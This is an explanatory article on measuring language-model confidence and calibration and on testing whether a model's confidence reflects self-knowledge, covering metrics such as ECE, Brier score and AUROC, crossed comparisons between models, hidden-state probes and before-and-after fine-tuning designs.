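# Testing a Fine-Tuned Language Model's Self-Knowledge by Comparing Confidence Across Instances, and Why Damaged Models Can Look Well Calibrated

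## Confidence, calibration and self-knowledge in language models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When people use these models to answer questions, wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones. Researchers therefore try to get the model's *confidence* in each answer, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct.

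In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3-4B, a small openly released model, and trained it further on seven question-answering and classification tasks. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034. This improvement doesn't by itself show that the model knows its own limits. Its confidence may now depend on what this particular model knows, but a model could reach the same figure by learning how often answers to such questions are right, or which questions are hard for any model. One way to separate these possibilities is to change the model, or take a second one, and check whether confidence differs where ability differs. This test requires first deciding what counts as the same model and where the confidence number comes from.

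### Fine-tuning, adapters and instances

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good replies. This is often followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs people prefer.

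Fine-tuning can change every weight, but a common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), uses fewer resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, where $B$ has (say) 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

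An *instance* is one set of weights. Qwen3-4B as released is an instance, Qwen3-4B with an adapter attached is another, and a separately trained model is a third. Two conversations with the same weights involve only one instance.

Fine-tuning can cause *capability damage*, a loss of ability beyond, or instead of, the change that the trainers intended. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original worked solutions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy on such problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on the model's own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. A *sham fine-tune* helps to detect such damage. It is a control copy trained for as many steps as the copy of interest, but on data that should not affect the tested knowledge.

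### Six ways to read confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the *answer-token probability*. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question one can look up the probability of the letter B. For a longer answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, often with a correction for length. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure this way, because the probability of a single answer is split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

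Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got around this with *P(True)*, the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right. They had the model answer a question, showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the proposed answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

The same researchers at Anthropic also trained models to estimate, before generating any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They called this *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and calculated the fraction that were right. They then added a small extra output to the network and trained it to predict that fraction from the question alone. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which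 rose to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question. The training adjusted the whole network along with the new output, which matters for comparisons between instances because the instance that produces P(IK) is not quite the one whose answers supplied the labels.

Besides timing, P(True) differs from P(IK) in being a claim about the world rather than about the instance making it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, point out that once an answer is written, whether it is correct no longer depends on which model wrote it. If a model answers a question correctly in 20 of 30 samples, the ideal P(IK) is about 0.67. The ideal P(True) is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and an outside expert could supply those values without having seen the model.

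A fourth way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, either as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This suits instruction-tuned models. Base models do it badly without further training. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in early experiments for *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, and they trained LoRA adapters to make base models state their confidence as a digit from 0 to 9.

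One can also ask a model the same question many times and measure the share of samples that agree on a single option. This share, called *output consistency*, does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the highest possible score.

The last reading comes from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the network computes on the way from question to answer, rather than from its output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes on seven datasets and found that simple linear ones were hard to beat, and that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance. The probes did clearly worse on kinds of data they had not been trained on. A probe also shows only what information can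 be extracted from the hidden states, and the model may not use all of it when it states a percentage.

These readings can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A finding about one reading therefore has to be tested separately on the others.

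### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and two are correct. Its accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident overall.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on this. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

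$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups, $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that set, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the gaps are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each has a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.15, where 0 is a perfect score.

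Papers calculate ECE differently, so a value of 0.10 may not mean the same thing in two papers. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of answers and counted only the model's top choice on multiple-choice questions. Others use ten groups that cover equal ranges of confidence, or score the model's confidence in every option.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the answers don't need to be grouped. The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81; the two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of which answers are correct. The Brier score depends on both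 calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence lowers the ECE from 0.15 to 0.05 but does not change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

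A real model can also be poorly calibrated and still discriminate fairly well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. After the researchers removed problems that were ill-posed or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, worse than always saying 0.5. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, almost the same as in the ten-answer example. The numbers were useless as probabilities, but they had some value for deciding which problem to try first. That AUROC is a rough estimate because it is based on nine successes, in one field, on problems the model chose for itself.

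### Why calibration is not self-knowledge

A model can also be perfectly calibrated when its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

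*Self-knowledge* here means confidence that depends on what a particular instance knows, not only on how hard the question is for models in general. It does not imply awareness. The stricter notion of *privileged access* requires a model to have information about itself that an equally capable outside observer with the same inputs lacks. An instance could have self-knowledge without privileged access if, for example, it based its confidence on a record of its past results that anyone could read.

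The main rival explanation for good confidence scores is *shared difficulty*, meaning difficulty that is common to all models and can be judged from the question alone. Most models know the capital of France and miss the same obscure facts, so confidence that merely falls with obscurity will be roughly right for nearly all of them. It can produce both a good ECE and a good AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues conceded in a footnote that P(IK) might be learning "how hard is this question in general?", and their comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models found only a small difference specific to each. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that probes can exploit shared difficulty to predict whether a model is right without access to that model's internal state. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) provides evidence that confidence reflects more than shared difficulty. It compared only answers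 to questions that the same share of three other models had solved, and stated confidence still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.74. However, three other models give only four levels of difficulty, and questions within a level can still vary considerably in difficulty.

So the conclusion about Qwen3-4B does not follow from its ECE. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.806 to 0.879, which rules out a constant confidence but does not rule out shared difficulty, particularly since the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test. In the same study, Xie and colleagues trained another copy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Its ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.117 while its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.785, so anyone who looked only at ECE would have seen an improvement. Nearly all of the fall in AUROC came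 from GSM8K, so it is weak evidence about DPO in general. Wang and colleagues describe a more general problem, which is that a great many different confidence functions are well calibrated on any one version of a model, and only some of them depend on what that version knows.

### Calibration in 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration, not a survey. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration figures, but later releases left them out.

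Outside researchers have found that instruction tuning can worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used answer-token probabilities to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but roughly tripled the ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns, raised it to 0.220. The increase varied widely between models. With both tuning and the template, the ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. These ECEs cover all four answer options, not just the chosen one. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, made three further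 comparisons of base and tuned models and also found that tuning raised confidence and worsened calibration, while accuracy changed little.

It is less clear which part of the tuning harms calibration. Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning and DPO, which push probability towards whatever earns reward. They argue that supervised fine-tuning on example answers favours calibration because it teaches the model to match the frequencies in its data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised tuning can also make calibration worse. The two results may be compatible, because supervised tuning should favour calibration only when the training data resemble the test data. They did for Xie and colleagues, but the multilingual study tuned models on general instruction data and tested them on something else.

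Some of the damage fine-tuning does to calibration is superficial. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The divisor was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any particular one, and calibration improved without the model learning anything about itself.

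Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and then asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. The experimenters supplied every answer, so an answer was the model's "own" only in that it appeared in the assistant's turn. Confidence changed even though the weights, question and answer stayed the same, so any comparison between instances has to hold the prompt format fixed.

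## Comparing two separately trained models

A second model can help test whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge or only how hard the questions are for both models, because no two models know exactly the same things. If model A's confidence depends on what A knows, it should fit A's pattern of right and wrong answers better than it fits model B's. Looking at A alone can't show this, because B misses most of the questions that A misses, so confidence based only on shared difficulty would also fit A's answers.

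### The crossed design

In a crossed design, both models, A and B, take the same test. Each also predicts, for each question, whether A will answer correctly and whether B will. This gives four scores: A predicting A, A predicting B, B predicting A, and B predicting B.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), in *Self-Awareness*, illustrated the design with invented numbers. He wrote the text at OpenAI in July 2022 and posted it on the forum LessWrong in February 2024. His two models, BigBot and OmegaStar, have similar sizes and architectures and trained on nearly the same data. BigBot gets 56% of the test right and OmegaStar 57%. Their predictions have these accuracies:

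| Predictor | Will BigBot be right? | Will OmegaStar be right? |
|---|---|---|
| BigBot | 95% | 90% |
| OmegaStar | 90% | 90% |

BigBot predicts itself better than it predicts OmegaStar. This could be because BigBot's answers are easier to predict, for instance if it does very well in some subjects and very badly in others. But OmegaStar predicts BigBot no better than it predicts itself, which counts against that explanation. BigBot also predicts itself better than OmegaStar predicts it. This could be because BigBot is the better predictor, but BigBot predicts OmegaStar no better than OmegaStar predicts itself.

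Kokotajlo wanted to detect introspection, meaning that a model knows something about itself directly and doesn't infer it from training data or observation. This is close to privileged access. Because BigBot and OmegaStar shared their training data, he argued that BigBot was unlikely to have learned more about BigBot from it than OmegaStar had, and concluded that BigBot could introspect. He left open whether OmegaStar could.

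The numbers are less decisive than that. Suppose each score is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the target's predictability and, where predictor and target are the same model, a self-advantage. Write $s_{AB}$ for A's score at predicting B. The combination

$$D = (s_{AA} + s_{BB}) - (s_{AB} + s_{BA})$$

cancels skill and predictability and leaves the two self-advantages added together. In the example, $D$ is 185 − 180, or 5 points. All 5 points may belong to BigBot, as Kokotajlo assumed. But the same four scores would also appear if each model had a self-advantage of 2.5 points and BigBot were 2.5 points more skilled and 2.5 points more predictable. They would even appear if only OmegaStar had a self-advantage and BigBot were 5 points ahead on both skill and predictability. The similar test results make Kokotajlo's reading the natural one, though a model's score on a test is not a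 measure of how well it predicts who will pass.

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed comparing self-reports between similar models and treating consistency as one sign that the reports are reliable. Agreement alone is weak evidence that confidence reports reflect self-knowledge, because two models that judged only how hard each question is would also agree.

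### Two models with 12 billion parameters

The day after Kokotajlo wrote his example, Kadavath and colleagues released a paper with a very similar experiment. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. In pretraining, one had gone through a high-quality dataset four times, while the other had gone through it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to produce P(IK) on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

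The two models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so the researchers concentrated on the 650 test questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the first set and 0.408 on the second. B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right, so P(IK) contained something specific to each model. If P(IK) had reflected only a question's general difficulty, both models' averages would have been higher on the same set. The differences were small, about 0.06, and each model's average was below 0.5 even on the questions that only it answered correctly.

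This result can be explained without private information. Each model had trained on a record of its own successes and may have learned from it which kinds of question it tends to get right. An outsider with the same record could learn that too. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained one copy of A on A's record and another on B's record, and did the same with B. If a model has private information about what it knows, it should be a better starting point than the other model for predicting which questions it gets right.

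They got this result only for B. On B's record, the copy that started from B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and the copy that started from A reached 0.846. On A's record, copies from both starting points reached 0.863. Restricting the test to questions where the models differed gave similar results. Kokotajlo began to doubt his method because he found it so implausible that only one of these models would introspect. He suspected that either the data were faulty or both models used some process other than introspection, one that was easier for B.

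A third possibility is that both models had the same modest self-advantage. For these scores $D$ is 0.026, which would give each model an advantage of 0.013. If B was also a better starting point for predicting either model, by 0.013, the four scores would come out as reported. This is plausible because B got more of the contested questions right. The scores were reported without error margins, and chance could account for some of the difference.

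### When another model is the better predictor

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the crossed design on larger and newer models. They collected and graded answers to MMLU questions, then used LoRA to train models to predict whether a given model's answer was correct. Each training set had close to 10,000 graded answers and each test set about 3,500. The predictor's input was either the question and the full answer or, as with P(IK), the question alone.

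When shown Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged them with 84.4% accuracy, while Llama judged its own with 80.7% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a predictor that knows the right answer can check whether the other model gave it. Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama 78.3%.

Hiding the answer removes most of that benefit. Qwen then predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. Xiao and colleagues interpret these similar accuracies as evidence against private knowledge. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same. AUROC is more informative because a constant prediction scores no better than chance. The table gives AUROCs for the crossed comparisons and values of $D$ calculated from the published figures.

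| Models A and B | Predictor sees | A on A | B on A | A on B | B on B | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12B models (Kadavath and colleagues) | question | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.872 | +0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.747 | +0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.728 | +0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | question | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.756 | +0.010 |
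| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.875 | 0.788 | −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | question and answer | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.804 | 0.775 | −0.028 |

$D$ is positive for every pair that saw only the question, which is compatible with a self-advantage of about 0.01 per model but also with none. The table includes two runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from the question alone, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730. Repeating a run can therefore shift a single score by 0.011, and $D$ combines the errors of four scores.

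The negative values probably arise because a model that has learned something false tends to approve its own wrong answer when it reads it back, while a model with different false beliefs is more likely to catch the mistake. Like P(True), this version of the test is about the answer rather than the model, so it provides little evidence about self-knowledge, whatever the values.

Training might also have overwritten some private signal that the original models had. To check, Xiao and colleagues had five models judge their own and one another's answers with no extra training. Self-judgement had no consistent advantage in this test either, and the strongest models tended to be the best at judging all the models' answers.

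A predictor can judge a model's answers well without being a copy of that model. In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models. This general predictor judged Qwen3-8B's own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers. The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many graded answers, which may account for part of its lead. But it also did well on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model whose answers it had never trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers.

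Removing the target model's name from the prompt lowered the predictor's AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, in a version that was given the question and the chosen letter. Most of what makes an answer predictable on MMLU is evidently common to many models.

### Testing only where the models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* argues that comparisons like these could miss a private signal even if one exists. The study trained probes on the hidden states of three similarly sized models from different developers: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The hidden states came from the end of the question, before any answer. A self-probe used a target model's own hidden states to predict whether that model would answer correctly. An outside probe made the same prediction from another model's hidden states.

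On the full test sets, outside probes did as well as self-probes for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. The exception was Gemma, whose self-probe did better than the outside probes on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so this advantage probably reflects richer representations rather than private knowledge.

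Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's hidden states contain a private signal of whether Llama will succeed, that signal is also correct about Gemma on about four factual questions out of five. An outside probe can therefore use it as a substitute for Gemma's own signal, and the two probes will score similarly even though each model has information about itself.

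To fix this, the researchers scored the probes only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one model of a pair gets right and the other gets wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, an outside probe could have learned to reverse the other model's signal, because in that subset one model is always wrong when the other is right.

Self-probes then performed better for all three models on all three factual datasets. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a target and as an outside source, self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and all of these leads were statistically significant. On Mintaka, the third factual dataset, only Llama's lead remained significant, and Qwen-3-32B had no lead. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would fit a signal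 that arises as the model retrieves a fact.

On mathematics, by contrast, the outside probes mostly did better than the self-probes. They led by 0.004 to 0.011 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and at most depths of the network on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems. This pattern is reasonable if a maths problem's difficulty can be judged from the problem itself, while success on a trivia question depends on what a particular model memorised.

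The factual result is evidence of a weak model-specific signal. The study reports each lead both as a difference and as a share of the outside probe's distance from a perfect score, and approximate AUROCs can be calculated from these two numbers. Gemma's self-probe reached about 0.75 on all TriviaQA questions. On the disagreement subset, it reached about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and the best outside probe reached about 0.50. For Llama, the self-probe reached roughly 0.50 on that subset and the best outside probe 0.49.

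The subset also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During training, the probe learns to treat Llama's recognition of a name as evidence that Gemma will succeed, because the two models usually succeed together. In the disagreement subset, Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds, so the same evidence pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. This explains part of the self-probe's lead. The lead still requires hidden states to carry information about their own model's success, but it overstates how much worse an outside observer would do on ordinary questions.

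### One scale of difficulty

Probes don't show whether a model uses such a signal when asked for its confidence. In *LLM Metacognition*, Moran and colleagues at Pareto.ai asked models for their own predictions. They took SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and removed the passages so that models had to answer from memory. Before answering, each of 19 models had to say yes or no when asked if it thought it could answer correctly.

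More accurate models were not noticeably more confident. Across the 19 models, average confidence rose by only 0.097 for each unit of average accuracy, a slope not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.5). The researchers examined what the models' yes-or-no verdicts had in common using tetrachoric correlation, a method from psychological testing. It treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden continuous score with a cut-off, and estimates how strongly two models' hidden scores correlate. A single factor, which the researchers interpret as perceived difficulty, explained 55% of the variance between models. On their account, all the models use about the same scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how hard a question must seem before they answer no.

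A second factor explained another 30%, which would be a problem for this account if the factor were real. The researchers scrambled the questions to remove any true pattern, while keeping each model's overall rate of yes answers, and still found a second factor that explained about 25%. They concluded that the factor is an artefact of models that answer yes, or no, to nearly everything.

They then tried to reproduce the 19 models' verdicts with a twentieth model, Mistral-7B, by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations and varying only the strength. When they chose a separate strength to match each of the 19 models, Mistral-7B agreed with each one about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected anyway, because two models that both usually say yes will agree on most questions whatever their reasons.

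Correlated confidence doesn't by itself show that models lack self-knowledge. If the models' abilities differed little from question to question, their confidence should be similar. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examines this with 20 models and six benchmarks. Performance, like confidence, lay close to a single scale, so confidence that follows one scale is a sensible policy for most questions. But the scales behind confidence and performance matched only on questions where all the models performed similarly. Where performance differed, models failed to predict their own relative advantage.

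The MathBench benchmark seemed to be an exception, because differences in confidence between two models followed differences in their performance. The study traced this to models trained to reason at length before replying, which solved the problem when they were supposed to estimate whether they could. The effect was significant only when one model of a pair was trained this way and the other was not. A model that has already worked out the answer is no longer predicting its success from what it knows about itself, so a test of P(IK) has to prevent models from solving the problem before they give their estimate.

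These negative results concern yes-or-no verdicts, which are a coarse measure. If a model's confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a question it was better able to answer than the other models, its verdict would be yes both times. This may partly explain why the verdicts show no model-specific signal while hidden states and trained P(IK) show a slight one. Models may also leave some information unused. In the 20-model study, a simple classifier that read the models' written reasoning about their confidence matched or beat their own judgements on three of the six benchmarks.

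### Ability and similarity

Two problems remain however carefully one chooses the questions. The first is that a more capable predictor can be more accurate without any access to the target. The quantity $D$ removes this effect only if greater skill raises accuracy equally for both targets, and Xiao and colleagues found large differences within one family of models. When the predictor could see the answers, using Gemma3-27B instead of Gemma3-4B as the predictor raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points when the smaller model was the target, but by only 3.1 points when the larger one was. For this pair $D$ is −11.3 points, which reflects the gap in ability and cannot sensibly be read as a lack of self-knowledge. Using pairs of equal overall ability reduces the problem, though two models with the same average can still be strong in different subjects.

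The other problem is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Suppose A estimates its chance of answering a question correctly from how familiar the subject is. That familiarity comes from A's training, so the estimate will fit A's record better than B's. This would be self-knowledge, but it would not demonstrate privileged access, since a third model trained on nearly the same data could predict A about as well. This resemblance may explain Kokotajlo's suspicion of a process that is easier "if you are model B".

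Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied 21 open models in two areas, grammar and word prediction, where the probability a model gives to a string of words directly measures what it has learned. The researchers asked each model questions, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and checked how well its answers predicted its own probabilities. To control for similarity between models, they also checked how well the same answers predicted the probabilities of another model with nearly identical knowledge. If models had privileged access, their answers should have predicted their own probabilities better than similarity alone would explain. The researchers found no evidence of this.

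Models might have access to their knowledge of grammar but not to their confidence in factual answers, or the reverse. The control applies to both, though, and most of the experiments above lack it. *Masked by Consensus* compared models from three developers, which differ in architecture, training data and much else. On factual questions, it found that a model's own hidden states were better than a rather different model's at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The hidden states of a nearly identical model might have predicted this equally well.

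The best comparison would therefore use two nearly identical, equally able models that differ in whether they know the answers to a set of questions chosen beforehand. Separately trained models rarely differ in only this way, but an experimenter can create such a pair by fine-tuning a copy of a model on a few facts that the original lacks. This doesn't change how hard the questions are for other models, so a general sense of difficulty gives the copy no reason to change its confidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a similar change to test whether a model's predictions about its own behaviour match how it behaves after the change. The corresponding test for confidence is whether the copy becomes more confident about the facts it has learned while its confidence about everything else stays the same.

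## Changing one model and checking whether its confidence follows

The before-and-after design compares a model with a modified copy and checks whether confidence changes with ability. Fine-tuning can make the copy forget some facts while it learns others, so its ability may improve on some questions and decline on others.

### Four groups of questions

An experimenter fixes a set of questions, a prompt format and one way of reading confidence. The original model answers every question, and the experimenter records its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right. The experimenter then puts the same questions to the modified copy in the same format. Every question falls into one of four groups. The numbers here are invented, for a test of 1,000 questions:

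| Group | Original | Copy | Questions | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | 520 | +0.02 |
| Lost | right | wrong | 80 | −0.10 |
| Gained | wrong | right | 100 | +0.15 |
| Neither right | wrong | wrong | 300 | +0.01 |

Accuracy barely changed, from 60% to 62%, but this hides 180 questions on which the two instances differ. If confidence follows ability, it should rise on the gained questions and fall on the lost ones. Write $\Delta(q)$ for the copy's confidence on question $q$ minus the original's, $G$ for the gained questions and $L$ for the lost ones. The contrast between the two groups is

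$$C = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q \in G}\Delta(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q \in L}\Delta(q)$$

In the example, $C$ is 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25. If fine-tuning had instead lowered confidence by 0.30 on every question, confidence would have fallen on the lost questions, as it should, but also on the gained ones, and $C$ would be −0.30 − (−0.30) = 0. $C$ is an illustration, not an established score, and the studies described below report other measures.

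To see what cancels, treat the confidence of instance $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$c_i(q) = s_i + d(q) + k_i(q)$$

Here $s_i$ is how confident the instance is in general, $d(q)$ is how easy the question is for any model, and $k_i(q)$ is the part that depends on what this instance knows. Comparing two instances on the same question removes $d(q)$. Comparing gained with lost questions then removes the difference in $s_i$, which leaves only the change in $k_i(q)$.

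The contrast also works for two separately trained models. For the two 12-billion-parameter models that Kadavath and colleagues compared, treating A as the original and B as the copy gives a contrast of 0.069 − (−0.054) = 0.123.

The groups of questions must be large enough to distinguish the contrast from zero. If the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, groups of 80 and 100 questions give the contrast a standard error of about 0.045, which is small enough to detect a contrast of 0.25 but not one of 0.05. The confidence must also be in the answer the instance gives, because the probability of the *correct* option rises on gained questions almost by definition. In *CaseEdit* (2025), a study of editing facts in small models, an edit made option D the right answer in place of option B, and most of the probability moved from B to D. This shows that the edit worked,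 but it is not evidence that the model can tell which answers it now gets right.

### Guesses, ceilings and topics

Some rival explanations remain after both subtractions. Lucky guesses also put questions in the wrong group. Suppose that on a four-option test neither instance knows the answers to 400 of the questions, and each guesses independently. About 75 of these (400 × ¼ × ¾) will land in the gained group by chance, and another 75 in the lost group. If the copy has also learned 50 other facts and forgotten 50, only 50 of the 125 questions in each group (40%) reflect a real change, and a true contrast of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.10.

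Asking each question several times reduces the problem. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, sampled five answers per question. They counted the model as able to answer a multiple-choice question if at least three answers were correct, but required only one correct answer on open-ended mathematics, where a lucky guess is less likely.

Ceilings cause the opposite error, a contrast where there should be none. Confidence cannot go above 1, and the original is usually more confident on questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Suppose its average confidence is 0.9 on the lost questions and 0.6 on the gained ones. If fine-tuning pushes confidence up by 0.2 everywhere, confidence on the gained questions rises by the full 0.2, to 0.8, but on the lost ones it can rise by only 0.1, to 1. The contrast is then 0.1, although the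 copy's confidence contains no information about what changed.

A copy that gives the same confidence to every question does even better. If it always reports 0.5, confidence falls by 0.1 on the gained questions and by 0.4 on the lost ones, for a contrast of 0.30. Rearranging the formula shows where this comes from:

$$C = \bigl(\bar c_{\text{copy},G} - \bar c_{\text{copy},L}\bigr) + \bigl(\bar c_{\text{orig},L} - \bar c_{\text{orig},G}\bigr)$$

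The bars stand for averages over a group. The left bracket measures how well the copy's confidence fits the copy's own successes, and the right bracket does the same for the original. For the constant copy, the left bracket is zero, so the whole contrast comes from the original. For the copy that hit the ceiling, the left bracket is −0.2, because its confidence is still higher on the questions it has lost the ability to answer. An experimenter should therefore report both brackets and expect both to be positive. If both are positive, the two instances rank the groups in opposite orders, which shifting or stretching a single scale of difficulty cannot produce. For the two 12-billion-parameter models, the brackets are 0.068 and 0.055.

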